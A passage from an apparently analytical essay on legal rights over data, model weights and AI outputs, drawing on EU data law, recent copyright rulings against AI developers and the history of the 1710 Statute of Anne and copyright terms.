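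The Commission also did not find that the right had blocked access to data on a large scale, and it attributed this partly to the 2004 rulings. Some public bodies, however, did try to use the right to restrict data. Local authorities in France tried to stop a genealogy website from reusing records, and lost in the country's highest administrative court. Practitioners reported that authorities elsewhere invoked the right to withhold census figures and official maps. A 2019 directive now forbids public bodies from using the right in this way.

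Database owners told the Commission that they relied mainly on contracts and technical barriers. In a 2015 case about a price-comparison company that had copied flight details from Ryanair's website, the European Court of Justice held that the directive's guarantees for users apply only to databases that the directive protects. An owner with no database right can therefore impose stricter contract terms on its customers than an owner who has one, so abolishing the right would not by itself make the data free to use.

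### The data producer's right

In January 2017 the Commission suggested something much broader, a "data producer's right" over the non-personal data that machines generate. It would have belonged to the machine's owner or long-term user, such as a company leasing a truck. The holder could have licensed the data and sued anyone who used it without permission. The Max Planck Institute, a German research body, explains that an owner can enforce such a right against everybody, whereas a contract can be enforced only against the other party to it.

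The best argument for letting buyers own the data from their machines was that it would give them bargaining power. Manufacturers often control the data from machines they have sold, and can prevent the buyer from sharing it with an independent mechanic or a rival software company. A farmer who owned the readings from her tractor could withhold them from the manufacturer or charge for them. Supporters also hoped that clear ownership would make data easier to trade, because a seller could then take legal action against a third party who obtained a leaked copy.

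Economists found few problems that such a right would solve. Wolfgang Kerber, whom Hugenholtz quotes, saw "no evidence" of a general shortage of incentives to produce and analyse data. Machines produce much of this data as a by-product, and sellers can already restrict resale by contract or keep the data and sell services based on it. The Commission's own research centre was more open to the idea that legal uncertainty harmed trade, but it too found no compelling case for intervening.

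Deciding who should own the data was harder still. The carmaker, the sensor supplier, the leasing firm that owns the vehicle and the driver all contribute to a car's record of an icy road, but none of them wrote it. If the law gave the right to one of them, the others could reasonably object, and if each had a veto, a developer would need four permissions to use one reading. With a book, the writer is usually the obvious first owner, even if she soon sells the right.

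A right over raw data would also have extended well beyond data from factory machines. Hugenholtz gives the example of a film shot on a digital camera, where the camera's owner could claim the recorded data while the director claimed the film. The Commission hoped to avoid this by protecting only the digital code and leaving the information free. Hugenholtz replies that copying a digital file copies both. A legal monopoly over facts is most harmful when they have only one source. If Rural had owned its subscribers' numbers, Feist could not have lawfully copied them to complete its directory.

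The proposal also had little support in industry. Germany's main business federation opposed a property right in data, even though carmakers had been among those asking for one. By April 2018 the Commission was reporting that the businesses and other groups it had consulted generally did not want a new kind of ownership and cared more about how to organise access. It published principles for fair data contracts instead and never proposed the right as law.

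### Access under the Data Act

The European Union's *Data Act* (2023), which has applied since September 2025, gives the farmer most of what she would gain from owning the data her tractor generates. She can get the data free of charge and have the manufacturer send it to a company she chooses. The manufacturer may use the non-personal data only under a contract with her. It can ask the receiving company for reasonable compensation, and independent bodies can settle disputes about the amount. Neither she nor that company may use the data to build a competing tractor.

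The farmer does not get a right to exclude everyone else from the data. If a neighbour's tractor measures the same field, the neighbour has a claim to those readings too. The act also prevents manufacturers from invoking the database right, which under Article 43, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 10 (Art. 43)*, "shall not apply" to data from connected products. DATUREX's *Recital 112* explains that holders of such data might otherwise use the right to hinder users from getting and sharing it.

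The right of access covers raw and lightly processed readings but not the conclusions a company draws from them with its own software. The manufacturer can also insist on confidentiality for trade secrets and, in exceptional cases, refuse to hand data over. Barriers to access were still a concern in October 2026, when FIGIEFA's *One year of the Data Act* (2026) announced a review of how more than 25 carmakers were applying the law. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the member states now want stronger protection for trade secrets. This would give manufacturers more grounds for refusing.

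Most search and chatbot logs fall outside the act because they do not come from a connected device. Another European law, the Digital Markets Act, requires Google to offer rival search engines anonymised data about queries and clicks on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. This requirement is probably a better model for logs than giving each user a property right, because one person's clicks are almost worthless to a developer and a new search company needs clicks from millions of people.

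### Privacy law and the person described

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people who can be identified in a log do have rights over the information about them, whoever recorded it. They can ask for a copy, have it deleted in some circumstances, or object to certain uses. A patient has these rights over the information about her in a hospital's notes, and the doctor gains none by writing them. *Data access and control in the area of connected devices* (2018), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, stresses that the GDPR gives nobody a share of the income from their data.

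Unlike property, such as the copyright authors held after 1710, data protection rights cannot be sold, so no standard contract can permanently take away a person's right to see her data or withdraw consent. But companies do not always need consent. In May 2025 Meta began training its models on the public posts of adult European users, relying on "legitimate interests" and offering a form for objections. A court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop it. Users who missed the form were not entitled to a fee, and objecting did not remove what earlier models had learned.

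The protection may soon shrink. In October 2026 the EU member states agreed on a negotiating position that would make it easier to train AI on personal data, though White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the GDPR's definition of such data. Campaigners call the training rule a blanket permission. Stroebele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the groups in the European Parliament were still far from agreement that month. Whatever the outcome, truly anonymous data will stay outside privacy law. A developer that needs only the patterns in users' clicks can often remove their identities, and the users then lose their privacy rights over the data.

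### Paying annotators

Annotators are in a different position, because they make the data deliberately and for money. *TIME* reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Their employer, Sama, was due $12.50 an hour for the work. A similar gap existed outside AI and Africa. A database company interviewed for the European Commission's study paid its software engineers €2,000 a month and the people who checked data by hand €300 to €400.

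A developer may use a worker's ratings for years after paying for them once. A property right in the ratings would let her refuse, which would give her something to bargain with. But an employer could require her to sign over the right on her first day, as booksellers demanded both copyright terms from their authors. Somebody would also have to trace each rating through every later model to pay royalties, and if a worker who earns $2 an hour rating 40 answers won a royalty worth a tenth of her pay, she would receive half a cent per rating. Adding 20 cents to her hourly wage would give her the same money without the tracing.

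Labour law is therefore the more promising tool. Under an EU directive that member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, people who work through an online platform count as its employees if it directs and controls them, unless the platform can prove otherwise. That could give annotators in Europe minimum wages and sick pay, but it doesn't cover those in Nairobi. A legislature could also make developers responsible for pay and conditions at their contractors abroad. If annotators also want a share of later income, they could follow the precedent of film actors, whose unions negotiated payments for repeat showings even though the actors own no part of the copyright.

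### What carries over from 1710

The most useful thing to borrow from the Statute of Anne is its stated purpose of encouraging new work. On present evidence, an exclusive right over logs, ratings or raw sensor readings would not lead people to collect much more of them. The strongest exception is an expensive survey made for sale, such as a map of soil quality across a continent, which someone else could copy from the first customer. If contracts proved too weak to protect the survey, a ban on wholesale copying would be enough. Anyone could still use individual readings or measure the soil again.

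Such a ban should also include a limited term "and no longer" and an open register, as the act did. The term should run separately for each version from the date of collection, since there may never be a publication date. The register would show what is protected. In 1710 anyone could look up at Stationers' Hall which books their owners had entered, whereas the Commission could not tell how many databases its right had produced.

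The price-complaint clause works better for data than it did for books. A bookseller who disliked a lower price could stop supplying the book, but a data holder subject to an access right must supply the data and can dispute only the price. A repair chain or a search company also has enough at stake to complain.

The Statute of Anne's rules about authors are the least applicable to data that is not creative expression. A sensor reading from a leased car, for example, has no author, so it makes little sense to name a first holder, and the right cannot later revert to an author. A legislature would do better to give separate claims to those who need the data, those it describes and those who were paid to make it.

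## Allocating control over model weights and outputs

A developer makes model weights deliberately and at great expense, whereas most sensor readings and click logs are by-products. Anyone who obtains the weights file can copy it cheaply. The London booksellers complained to Parliament about a similar problem in 1709, when other printers were reprinting books the booksellers had paid for. But a law made for books suits weights poorly, because nobody writes the numbers in a weights file and a developer can earn money from them without publishing them.

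### Secrecy and security

Developers of closed models mainly rely on keeping the weights secret. The weights stay on servers the developers control, and customers send in questions and receive answers without getting a copy. If an employee takes the weights to a competitor, the developer can sue under trade secret law. Trade secrecy has no end date and requires no registration or library copies, so it resembles the Stationers' perpetual rights more than the rights the Statute of Anne created.

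Trade secret protection is weaker than a printing monopoly in one respect. It forbids only improper ways of getting the secret, so a rival may train a similar model independently. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, note that American trade secret law also expressly allows reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it functions. In 2024 researchers recovered the values of one layer in each of two closed OpenAI models by sending them queries, although one layer is not enough to run a model.

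Model weights are no longer secret once they are published. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and someone soon posted them online. Meta sent copyright takedown notices to websites that hosted them, but gave up as copies spread and people contested the notices.

### Why copyright probably does not cover weights

Those notices assumed that Meta owned a copyright in the weights, which Henderson and Lemley doubt for two reasons. US copyright law requires a human author, and software computes the weights. It also excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", and weights only determine how a model turns inputs into outputs.

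The best counter-example is compiled software, which courts protect even though it consists of ones and zeros that people cannot read. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas no human text lies behind the weights. Their reply is persuasive for a general model trained on much of the public web, but less so for a small model that someone trains on a hand-picked collection to produce a particular style. Copyright protects a photograph because the photographer chose the subject, the angle and the light, even though she did not choose each pixel.

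A developer could also argue that the weights are a creative compilation of the training data, but taking everything a crawler can find involves little creative selection. The argument would help the writers who are suing developers, because they say that weights contain their works, which developers usually deny. Copyright probably protects the software that loads and runs a model, but a competitor can easily write a replacement.

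In Europe, the database right is a more promising candidate. An article published by Wolters Kluwer argues that a weights file is a collection of separate numbers, each of which a computer can retrieve. The definition of a database is broad, and the European Court of Justice has accepted that a topographical map meets it. But the court counts only investment in obtaining existing material, and training creates the weights. The article answers that numbers already exist, or that training merely organises information already in the data. That reasoning would also have protected the British Horseracing Board's lists of runners, since the horses and their names already existed, but the Board lost its case.

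A single weight is also meaningless without the rest, unlike a street on a map. If the right did apply, the French developer Mistral could claim it for its models, but most of its American and Chinese competitors could not, because only European makers qualify. Anyone who adapted a protected model would probably need its maker's permission, since an adapted model reuses most of the original.

### Whether model licences bind anyone

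Some developers forbid commercial use of their models, and many forbid harmful uses such as impersonating real people. As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its conditions on harmful use, despite many violations. Developers do close accounts, as OpenAI did when it banned the maker of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a candidate for US president. But a developer cannot close the account of someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

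A licence is enforceable as a contract only against someone who has agreed to it. American courts usually enforce terms that a user has to click to accept, but not terms that are only posted on a website. People often re-upload open-weight models with the terms changed or missing, and someone who downloads one of those copies has not agreed to anything with the developer. If the developer owned a copyright in the weights, it could sue that person even without an agreement.

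Even a valid contract may be unenforceable in the United States, where federal copyright law overrides state law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Courts disagree about how far this "preemption" extends. In 1996 one appeals court enforced a licence that restricted commercial use of a telephone listings database, although *Feist* had left such listings free to copy, reasoning that a contract binds only the people who agree to it. In 2022 another appeals court rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that it was trying to control copying by contract.

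Henderson and Lemley expect conditions against harmful use to survive more often than conditions that protect a business, because a ban on impersonation, for example, serves privacy and has little to do with copying. A ban on commercial use falls in between, because it resembles a demand for payment, which courts usually enforce, but also lets a developer shut out competitors whatever they offer to pay.

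They would prefer legislatures to forbid harmful uses directly, and for serious harms they are right. A statute applies even to people who never accepted a developer's terms, and the developer cannot waive it for a good customer. Private terms can also deter useful work. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, once threatened to "come find" users whose infringements cost it money, while researchers were testing whether models reproduced copyrighted images. It later dropped the threat. California nevertheless requires some developers to put certain conditions in their licences, and the effect of that requirement depends on how enforceable the licences are.

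### The Munich rulings

Writers and musicians argue that if a model can reproduce a song, its weights contain a copy of that song, and the developer needs permission to keep or distribute the weights.

A Munich court accepted this on 11 November 2025 in a case that GEMA, the German collecting society for music, brought against OpenAI. Simple prompts had made ChatGPT reproduce large parts of the lyrics of well-known German songs, often word for word. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the judges thought the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be coincidence. OpenAI argued that its models store learned patterns rather than texts, but the court said it did not matter how memorisation worked, since the lyrics were "reproducibly contained in the model".

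Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that Germany's exception for text and data mining covered the copying needed to prepare OpenAI's training data but not the memorised lyrics. The court held that keeping whole lyrics went beyond extracting information such as grammar and word frequencies. It also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026).

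On 31 July 2026, the same chamber ruled against Suno, an American music generator, in a case about six compositions, including "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* reports that Suno had admitted training on them without paying. GEMA's staff typed in the original lyrics, a title and a musical style, but no instructions about melody or harmony. They had to enter the same prompt four times to get a close match for one song and 176 times for another (PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*).

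Suno argued that its weights held only learned patterns and that GEMA had deliberately brought about the resemblance. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the court found it enough that the parameters fixed the work in a form that technical means could make perceptible, even without a separate audio file inside the model. The judges compared this with MP3 and JPEG files, which also discard detail. They ordered Suno to stop storing the six works in its model and to stop offering that model in Germany, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. The judgment can be appealed.

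The court applied American law to the training, which took place in the United States, and found that it was not fair use. GEMA won on this point largely because of the outputs. SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026) notes that the judges drew on *Bartz*, where Judge Alsup had said that the case would have been different if the outputs had been infringing.

The evidence of memorisation is stronger for some songs than for others. A match after four attempts is hard to explain unless the model retained the tune. A match after 176 attempts is weaker evidence, because GEMA had many more chances to find a resemblance and the original lyrics already dictated much of the rhythm. A useful comparison would be to give the same prompts to a model that was not trained on the song and count how often its output came equally close. The judges made the musical comparisons themselves and refused Suno's request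 for an independent expert.

### Getty v. Stability AI

The High Court in London reached the opposite result a week before the first Munich ruling. Getty Images, a photo agency, had sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, but it still claimed that the weights were an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

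The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that Stable Diffusion does not store its training images. The image collection took up about 220 terabytes, roughly 64,000 times the size of the 3.44-gigabyte weights. She held that something cannot be an infringing copy if it has never contained a copy, and called Getty's central argument "entirely misconceived" (quoted in Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, 2025).

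Her ruling conflicts with Munich less than the results suggest. She accepted that models can memorise images that appear many times in the training data, but Getty had not shown that this model had memorised any of Getty's photographs. Taylor Wessing attributes the different outcomes mainly to the evidence, and that seems right. An English court shown a model that reproduced a famous photograph on request might well find that the model contained a copy.

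Getty argues on appeal that weights can be an infringing copy even if they contain no copy (Tobitt (2025)). It took that argument to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) reports. If Getty wins, a developer could train lawfully abroad and still infringe by bringing the weights into Britain. The 1710 act also banned unauthorised imports, but an imported book contained the protected text. A legislature that wants to control foreign training should do so openly, since calling every trained model a copy would confuse a model trained on a work with a copy of that work.

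The European Court of Justice may not settle the question soon. Its first case on generative AI concerns Google's Gemini and a Hungarian publisher. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) treats the use of works for training as involving reproduction. But Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the training questions, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

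### How much of a book the weights can hold

*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi, 2024) offers a theory to support the claim that weights contain copies. Training rewards a model for predicting its data, so the paper describes the weights as a compressed version of that data and a prompt as the key that unpacks part of it. The paper tests Meta's Llama 3 on "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a grammatical but meaningless sentence that the linguist Noam Chomsky invented in 1957. After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 0.2, against 0.003 for "red" or "blue", and it gave each remaining word a probability above 0.9. A model that had learned only the general rules of English would not give those words such high probabilities.

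A model's weights are too small to hold all the text it was trained on. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. At 17 bits each, they take up about 230 times as much space as the weights of the 70-billion-parameter version. Fifteen trillion tokens equal about 115 million novels of 130,000 tokens each. At 17 bits per token, the weights could hold only about 500,000 of those novels, even if they stored nothing else. Better compression would fit in more, but most of the text would still be impossible to recover.

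The text a model retains word for word tends to appear often in its training data. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues, including Lemley, tested how likely models were to continue passages from particular books word for word. Llama 3.1 had at least an even chance of producing the next 50 tokens exactly for 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel, compared with 0.13 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in the case against Meta.

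Some experts reject the idea that weights contain works. According to Pinsent Masons, they think a model holds information in an atomised form and assembles it only when somebody enters a prompt. That describes the mechanism fairly, but text can be stored in a form that isn't readable, as it is in a zip file. If a short prompt reliably makes a model reproduce a chapter that the prompt does not contain, the chapter's wording must come from the weights.

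Memorisation is therefore a good reason to give the owner of a memorised work a claim against the developer, but a poor basis for paying creators in general. J. K. Rowling would have a strong claim and Kadrey almost none, even though Meta trained on books by both. Developers could also reduce their liability without paying anyone for what the model had learned, by removing duplicates from the training data so that less text remains in the weights.

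### Developers, data creators and the public

The developer has the most obvious claim to control the weights, because it paid for the computing power and the engineers. But the usual reason for granting such a right, to encourage investment, is weaker here than it was for books. Developers have spent billions of dollars on training even while lawyers doubted that developers would own the weights. They earn the money back by selling access to their models, and keeping the weights secret protects that business. The investment argument is stronger for a company that publishes its weights, because a rival that didn't pay for the training can host the same model more cheaply.

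Developers also say they need control to keep models safe. A company that runs its own model can fix faults and cut off dangerous users, and a right in the weights would let it sue someone who removed the safeguards from a downloaded copy. But safety duties do not have to follow ownership. An airline, for example, is responsible for maintaining a plane it leases. A statute could impose duties on whoever trains, modifies or runs a model, so that developers could not use safety as a pretext for excluding competitors.

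Data creators can argue that the model could not have been trained without their work. That is true of them as a group, but if every creator were a co-owner with a veto, any one of them could block use of the weights. The public also has a claim, because the training data includes old books, government documents and facts that nobody owns. In 1710, the Statute of Anne gave readers an end date for the right in each new book and copies in nine libraries, but no share of ownership. Similar limits on a right in weights would serve the public better than shares.

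### What one book contributes

If a developer set aside $1 billion for the creators of a 15-trillion-token corpus and divided the money in proportion to the length of their works, a 130,000-token book would earn its author $8.67, because it makes up about one part in 115 million of the corpus. That is less than a quarter of the per-book cost of administering the *Bartz* settlement.

At the HarperCollins deal's rate of $5,000 a title, text equal to 115 million books would cost about $577 billion. A developer can pay that rate for a few thousand selected books, but not for the whole corpus.

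The $8.67 figure may understate a book's value to the model, because counting tokens gives a page of a carefully edited textbook the same weight as a page of advertisements. Developers themselves weight sources unequally, often training a model on the better ones several times. If books made up 5 per cent of the corpus and a law gave them half of the $1 billion because of their quality, each book would receive about $87. Lawmakers would have to choose that weighting, and no experiment can identify a single correct one.

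Testing a model without the book would not settle the book's value either. If a model can learn to spell from either of two dictionaries, and spelling adds $100 to its value, removing one dictionary changes nothing, so each seems worthless. Removing both lowers the model's value by $100. Economists handle such cases with the Shapley value, which averages what each item adds over every order in which the items could be added. It gives each dictionary $50. Two dictionaries have only two possible orders, but millions of works have far too many to compute the Shapley value exactly, and approximations for large models are still rough.

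The share also does not measure harm. A travel guide may contribute very little to a model and still lose most of its readers to that model. Dividing a pool by contribution pays the guide's author only for what the model learned from the guide. Compensating the author for lost readers would require evidence of lost sales.

The small figure is a good argument against giving each creator a share in controlling the weights, but a weak one against paying creators at all. Collecting societies could pay more for the works that matter most in a field and use the rest for grants, without tracing each sentence through the model.

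### The chip law of 1984

The United States has already created a right for an industrial product that copyright did not fit. Designing the layout of a computer chip takes a lot of engineering work, but by the early 1980s a competitor could photograph a chip's layers and copy them for a fraction of the cost. Copyright was a doubtful remedy because the layout served a function. Congress passed the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act in 1984 instead of stretching copyright to cover chip layouts.

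The act protects an original layout for ten years from registration or first commercial use, whichever comes first. Owners lose the right if they do not register within two years of that first use. The right initially belongs to the person who created the layout or, for work done on the job, to the employer. Competitors may copy a layout to study it, and may use what they learn in an original layout of their own. In 1992 an appeals court upheld a verdict against the chipmaker AMD, which had defended its layout as the product of reverse engineering.

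Owners have rarely sued since then. Chips became harder to copy from photographs as manufacturing grew more specialised, so the act soon mattered less. A rule that protected foreign companies only if their own countries offered something similar had more effect abroad, and Japan and the European Community quickly passed their own laws.

| Question | Chip layouts, US law of 1984 | A similar right in weights |
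|---|---|---|
| Why is copying a threat? | Customers get the chip and can examine it | Only people with the file can copy it |
| Who holds the right first? | The designer or employer | The developer |
| What counts as copying? | Reproducing the layout | Copying the file, or supplying a modified version |
| What may rivals do? | Study it and design their own | Train their own model, including on lawfully obtained outputs |
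| What must the owner do? | Register within two years | Register, and give the public access in some form |

Model weights differ from chips mainly in that a developer can earn money from them without handing them over, while a chipmaker has to hand over the chip. Secrecy already protects weights that a developer keeps on its own servers, and adding a new right would give the public nothing in return. A legislature should therefore offer the right only to developers that publish their weights or place them with a public body.

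None of the proposals discussed here follows the design of the Statute of Anne. Wolters Kluwer's article would apply the existing database right. Franceschelli and colleagues would combine that right with claims for the owners of the training data, and Henderson and Lemley are wary of private control over things copyright leaves free. Combining the chip law's narrow scope with the Statute of Anne's conditions extrapolates from both laws, and nobody has tried it.

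Adapted models would need their own rule. Suppose a hospital downloads a protected model and trains it further on its own radiology reports. The hospital should hold the right in its changes, and the original developer should hold the right in the rest. If the developer could refuse permission, it could take control of the hospital's work. A fixed fee for commercial adaptations would protect the developer's investment without giving it a veto, and adaptations for research could be free.

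### Who owns what a model produces

In the United States, nobody owns the copyright in an output that a machine produced without human creativity. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register an image called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* with his AI system as its author. The Copyright Office refused, the courts agreed, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*). That left the rule in place without the Supreme Court endorsing it. Thaler had said that the machine worked alone, so his case does little to settle whether people who use AI as a tool can own copyright in the results.

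The Copyright Office draws that line by asking who determined the details. If a user asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the model determines the rhymes and the words, so the poem has no copyright. The Office treats such a prompt like instructions to a commissioned artist. It registered *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic with AI-generated pictures, but only for the human author's text and arrangement. Jason Allen, who won an art competition with an AI-generated picture, said he had entered at least 624 prompts. As in *Feist*, effort alone was not enough, and the Office refused to register the picture unless he gave up any claim to the AI-generated parts.

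British law has taken the opposite approach since 1988. When a work has no human author, the law treats whoever made "the arrangements necessary" for creating it as its author, and protects the work for 50 years. That phrase could mean the user who wrote the prompt or the developer who built the system. In 2006 an English judge applied it to images that appeared during a video game and decided that their author was the game's designer, not the player. The government now proposes to abolish this protection, though people who make creative choices with the help of AI would keep ordinary copyright.

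Abolition fits the purpose of the 1710 act better, because people need no encouragement to make a picture that takes ten seconds and costs a few cents. It will be difficult to prove how much of a work a machine did, because a person who wants copyright has a strong reason to hide it. Applicants to the US Copyright Office must disclose AI-generated material, but the Office can rarely check their disclosures.

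### Terms that forbid training on outputs

Developers generally give users whatever rights the developers have in the outputs, which may be none. Many also forbid users to train competing models on those outputs. Henderson and Lemley found such terms at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Meta had a similar ban in its Llama 2 licence but lifted it in 2024 for Llama 3.1, requiring instead that the name of a model trained on the outputs begin with "Llama".

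Henderson and Lemley consider these bans the most likely to fail of all the terms they examined. A developer trying to stop a rival from copying text that the developer does not own would be in much the same position as Genius was against Google. Courts are also suspicious of conditions that forbid competition. In 1990 an appeals court refused to enforce the copyright in a computer program because its owner had made licensees promise not to develop competing software for 99 years. The developers themselves have argued in court that they may train on other people's writing without permission.

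Developers can fairly complain that a rival that trains on a leading model's answers can skip much of the expense of working out what a good answer looks like. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude for this purpose. But fraud is wrong whatever the answers are used for, and a developer can take action against it without having any right over the answers.

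The 1710 act let readers learn from a book and write a competing one, and the chip law lets competitors study a layout. A legislature could apply the same principle to AI by tying a developer's control over training on its outputs to the terms on which it trained on other people's works. A developer that used those works without permission, under fair use or a similar exception, could not forbid others to train on outputs they had obtained honestly. If it had to pay for the works, it could charge rivals for large-scale use of its outputs, at a rate set in the same way. The developer could still limit the number of queries from each account, but it could not charge anyone who found its outputs on a public website.

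## Setting how long control should last

A right to control model weights or the use of works for training needs an end date. American law protects a chip layout for ten years, European law protects a database for 15, and copyright in a novel usually lasts until 70 years after the author's death. In 1710 Parliament chose 14 years for a new book and 21 for a book already in print. It probably took these terms from a 1624 patent law rather than working them out from the costs of publishing.

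### Where 14 and 21 years came from

English monarchs used to grant people the sole right to make or sell something. Some grants attracted foreign craftsmen with useful skills, while others raised money or rewarded favourites at court. In 1598 Elizabeth I gave Edward Darcy a monopoly on playing cards for 21 years. *Commentary on the Statute of Monopolies 1624* (Deazley, 2008) traces complaints about such grants through several parliaments to the act of 1624, which declared monopolies unlawful with a few exceptions. Under section 6 of the act, which the official revised text (dated 1991) calls the *Statute of Monopolies 1623*, the Crown could still grant the sole making of a new kind of product for up to 14 years. Existing grants for inventions stayed valid if they ran for no more than 21 years. Parliament later borrowed these terms for copyright, although the 1624 act had exempted royal grants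 over printing.

The economist Fritz Machlup traced the 14-year term to apprenticeship. An apprentice trained for seven years, so an inventor with a 14-year patent could teach a new technique to two sets of apprentices, and a 21-year term would allow for three. This reasoning makes some sense for patents in crafts such as glassmaking, but not for rights in books.

Other numbers were available, including the pamphleteer's ten years and Locke's 50 or 70. Locke offered his figures as a supposition and gave more thought to which works nobody should own. Deazley (2008) reports in *Commentary on Locke's Second Treatise on Government (1690)* that Locke found it absurd for anyone living to claim property in the works of authors who wrote before printing existed. In 1695 Locke drafted a clause for a printing bill that his friends were promoting. It would have given authors the sole right to reprint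 a book if they delivered three copies for the king's library and the two universities. Locke left the number of years blank.

Locke's friends Edward Clarke and John Freke, both lawyers, replied that authors needed no such clause, because they could already sue for damages if another person printed their books. This disagreement foreshadowed the biggest copyright dispute of the next century. If the right came from a statute, Parliament could end it after any number of years, but an end date in a statute might not end a right that already existed.

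### The claim to a perpetual right

The 21-year term for old books ended in April 1731. After Parliament refused to extend it, the London booksellers turned to the courts, and from 1743 they sued Scottish printers who were reprinting books whose terms had expired. They argued that authors had always owned their works under the common law, the rules judges develop case by case, and that the act of 1710 had only added penalties. If so, a bookseller who bought a work from its author would own the rights to it forever.

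The question became urgent when Alexander Donaldson, an Edinburgh bookseller, opened a shop in London and advertised books at 30 to 50 per cent below the usual London prices. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Millar v. Taylor (1769)*, describes how the bookseller Andrew Millar failed to stop Donaldson and then chose a weaker opponent, a Berwick printer named Robert Taylor. Taylor had sold copies of James Thomson's poem *The Seasons*. Thomson had died in 1748, and the statutory right in the poem had expired.

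Millar died before the judgment, but his side won by three judges to one. Lord Mansfield, the chief justice, thought it just that an author should profit from "his own Ingenuity and Labour". The majority found nothing in the act that took away the author's older right, even though the act granted the printing right for a fixed term "and no longer". Justice Yates objected that the majority had forgotten the rest of mankind, since the owner of a perpetual right could charge any price for a book or suppress it altogether. In 1770 another court permanently banned Taylor from printing the poem again.

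The ban on perpetual rights came four years later, in a case about the same poem. Thomas Becket had won a permanent injunction against Donaldson, who appealed to the House of Lords, then the highest court. Eleven judges advised the peers, and histories usually report that six of them thought the act had ended the common law right. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Donaldson v. Becket (1774)*, argues that the record misstated one judge's opinion and that a majority of six to five thought the right had survived. The peers did not have to follow the judges' advice. Lord Camden warned that learning would be "locked up in the hands of the Tonsons and the Lintots", two families of booksellers, and the House lifted the injunction. After that, with a handful of exceptions, nobody could hold a monopoly on a printed text for more than 28 years, as *Publishing, authorship, and reading* (2009) notes.

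In 1775 Parliament gave the universities a perpetual right in books that authors had donated to them, provided they used the income for education. The right ended if a university sold it. Parliament evidently minded perpetual control much less when the holder could not sell it and had to spend the income on education.

The end date in the Statute of Anne therefore took 64 years to become secure. For weights, the threat to an end date would come from trade secrecy and contracts, which have no fixed end. If a law gave developers three years of protection for weights they publish, a developer could still require everyone who downloads the file to promise never to copy it, and then enforce that promise in the tenth year. The law should say that such promises lapse when the right does. Conditions against harmful uses could continue, since they serve a different purpose.

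### What the 1814 extension did to authors' pay

Parliament lengthened the term in 1814 to 28 years or the rest of the author's life, whichever was longer. Deazley shows that the life term entered the bill almost by accident. Samuel Egerton Brydges, an author and member of the Commons, gave notice of it the day before the bill's third reading, and the official record contains no debate. Nobody had campaigned for it, whereas owners of valuable old works have lobbied for most modern extensions, and this makes the 1814 act unusually useful to economists.

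*Copyright and the Profitability of Authorship* (MacGarvie and Moser, 2015) uses publishers' ledgers and letters to show what 11 publishers paid 105 authors for 207 works of fiction between 1800 and 1829. Some authors sold the copyright for a lump sum, and others took a share of the profits, nearly always half.

| Payment per title, in pounds of 1800 | 1800–1814 | 1815–1829 |
|---|---|---|
| Median, all authors | £84 | £166 |
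| Average, all authors | £164 | £494 |
| Median without Walter Scott | £83 | £132 |
| Average without Scott | £155 | £248 |
| Average lump sum without Scott | £174 | £371 |
| Median profit share, where there was no lump sum | £48 | £46 |

For comparison, a working man earned about £24 in 1800. Scott received an average of £2,571 for each of his 15 novels after 1814, which accounts for much of the rise. Excluding him, average pay still rose by 60 per cent.

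If the longer term caused the increase, younger authors should have gained most, because they had more years to live. Average lump sums for authors under 30 did rise from £85 to £427, but each average is based on five books. MacGarvie and Moser call their findings mainly descriptive and do not claim that the act caused the rise.

Strumpf (2015), in *Comment on "Copyright and the Profitability of Authorship"*, finds the increase convincing but hard to explain. Very few books sold many copies after 28 years, yet publishers were paying young authors far more before anyone knew how a book would sell. He suggests publishers may have been paying to secure the authors' later books.

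A rough calculation supports his doubts. Suppose a 25-year-old's novel earned the same profit every year for 40 years, and the publisher wanted a return of 5 per cent a year. When the author sold the copyright, the last 12 years of profits would add only about 15 per cent to the value of the first 28. Hardly any novel sells that steadily, so the extra years would usually add even less, yet lump sums for young authors rose by 400 per cent. A growing readership or Scott's success probably explains more of the rise than the act does.

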